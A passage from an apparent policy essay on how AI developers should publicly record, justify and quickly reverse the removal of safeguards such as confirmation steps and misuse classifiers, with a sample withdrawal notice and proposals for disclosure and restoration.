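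All three regimes concern severe or catastrophic risks, so they would mostly not cover Google's harassment filter, ChatGPT's caution with distressed users or the confirmation step in the running example. Consumer-protection or privacy law might still apply to these.

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. This would make the existing duties far more useful with little extra work, since the developer already knows what it changed. A similar list of changes to safeguards would fill the larger gap, at least for safeguards that a developer has relied on in a published argument that a model is safe.

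### The withdrawal notice and the way back

A useful public notice can be short. The company might write: "We no longer ask customers to confirm irreversible actions, except for a random 5%. We expect at most 16 more wrong actions a week than if we had kept the step. If we count 95 in any four weeks, we will restore it." Anyone could later check whether the company kept its word. The notice should also link to the test results, name the person who approved the change, and list the step's other functions and whatever has replaced each one.

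A full notice about a change to a misuse safeguard could help attackers, and a developer is often justified in keeping secret how a classifier works. Hiding the classifier's removal is much harder to justify. Even without a full notice, the developer can state what kind of safeguard it changed, whether protection went up or down, and who outside the company has seen the evidence. It can give the details to a reviewer or regulator first and publish more once the replacement has held up under attack.

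Anthropic already keeps a record of this kind for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, which Anthropic reports completing in October, was to build an automated system that finds ways past its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic could run that system against the old and new versions of Fable 5's biology classifier and publish both success rates, which would supply much of the evidence missing from its August announcement.

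Restoring a safeguard should take far less authority than removing it. If removal needed two signatures, one on-call engineer should be able to reverse it at any hour and explain afterwards. A customer could lose a database if restoration is delayed, whereas restoring a safeguard needlessly only means a few days of extra confirmations.

The company also has to keep the old safeguard working by naming someone to maintain it, updating it for new models, and repeating the restore drill. Otherwise the safeguard will go out of date, as Google Cloud's filters do. Maintenance takes money and attention, so the notice should include a date for deciding whether to delete the code. For the confirmation step, a sensible date would be after the holdout has ended and the next model has passed the same tests.
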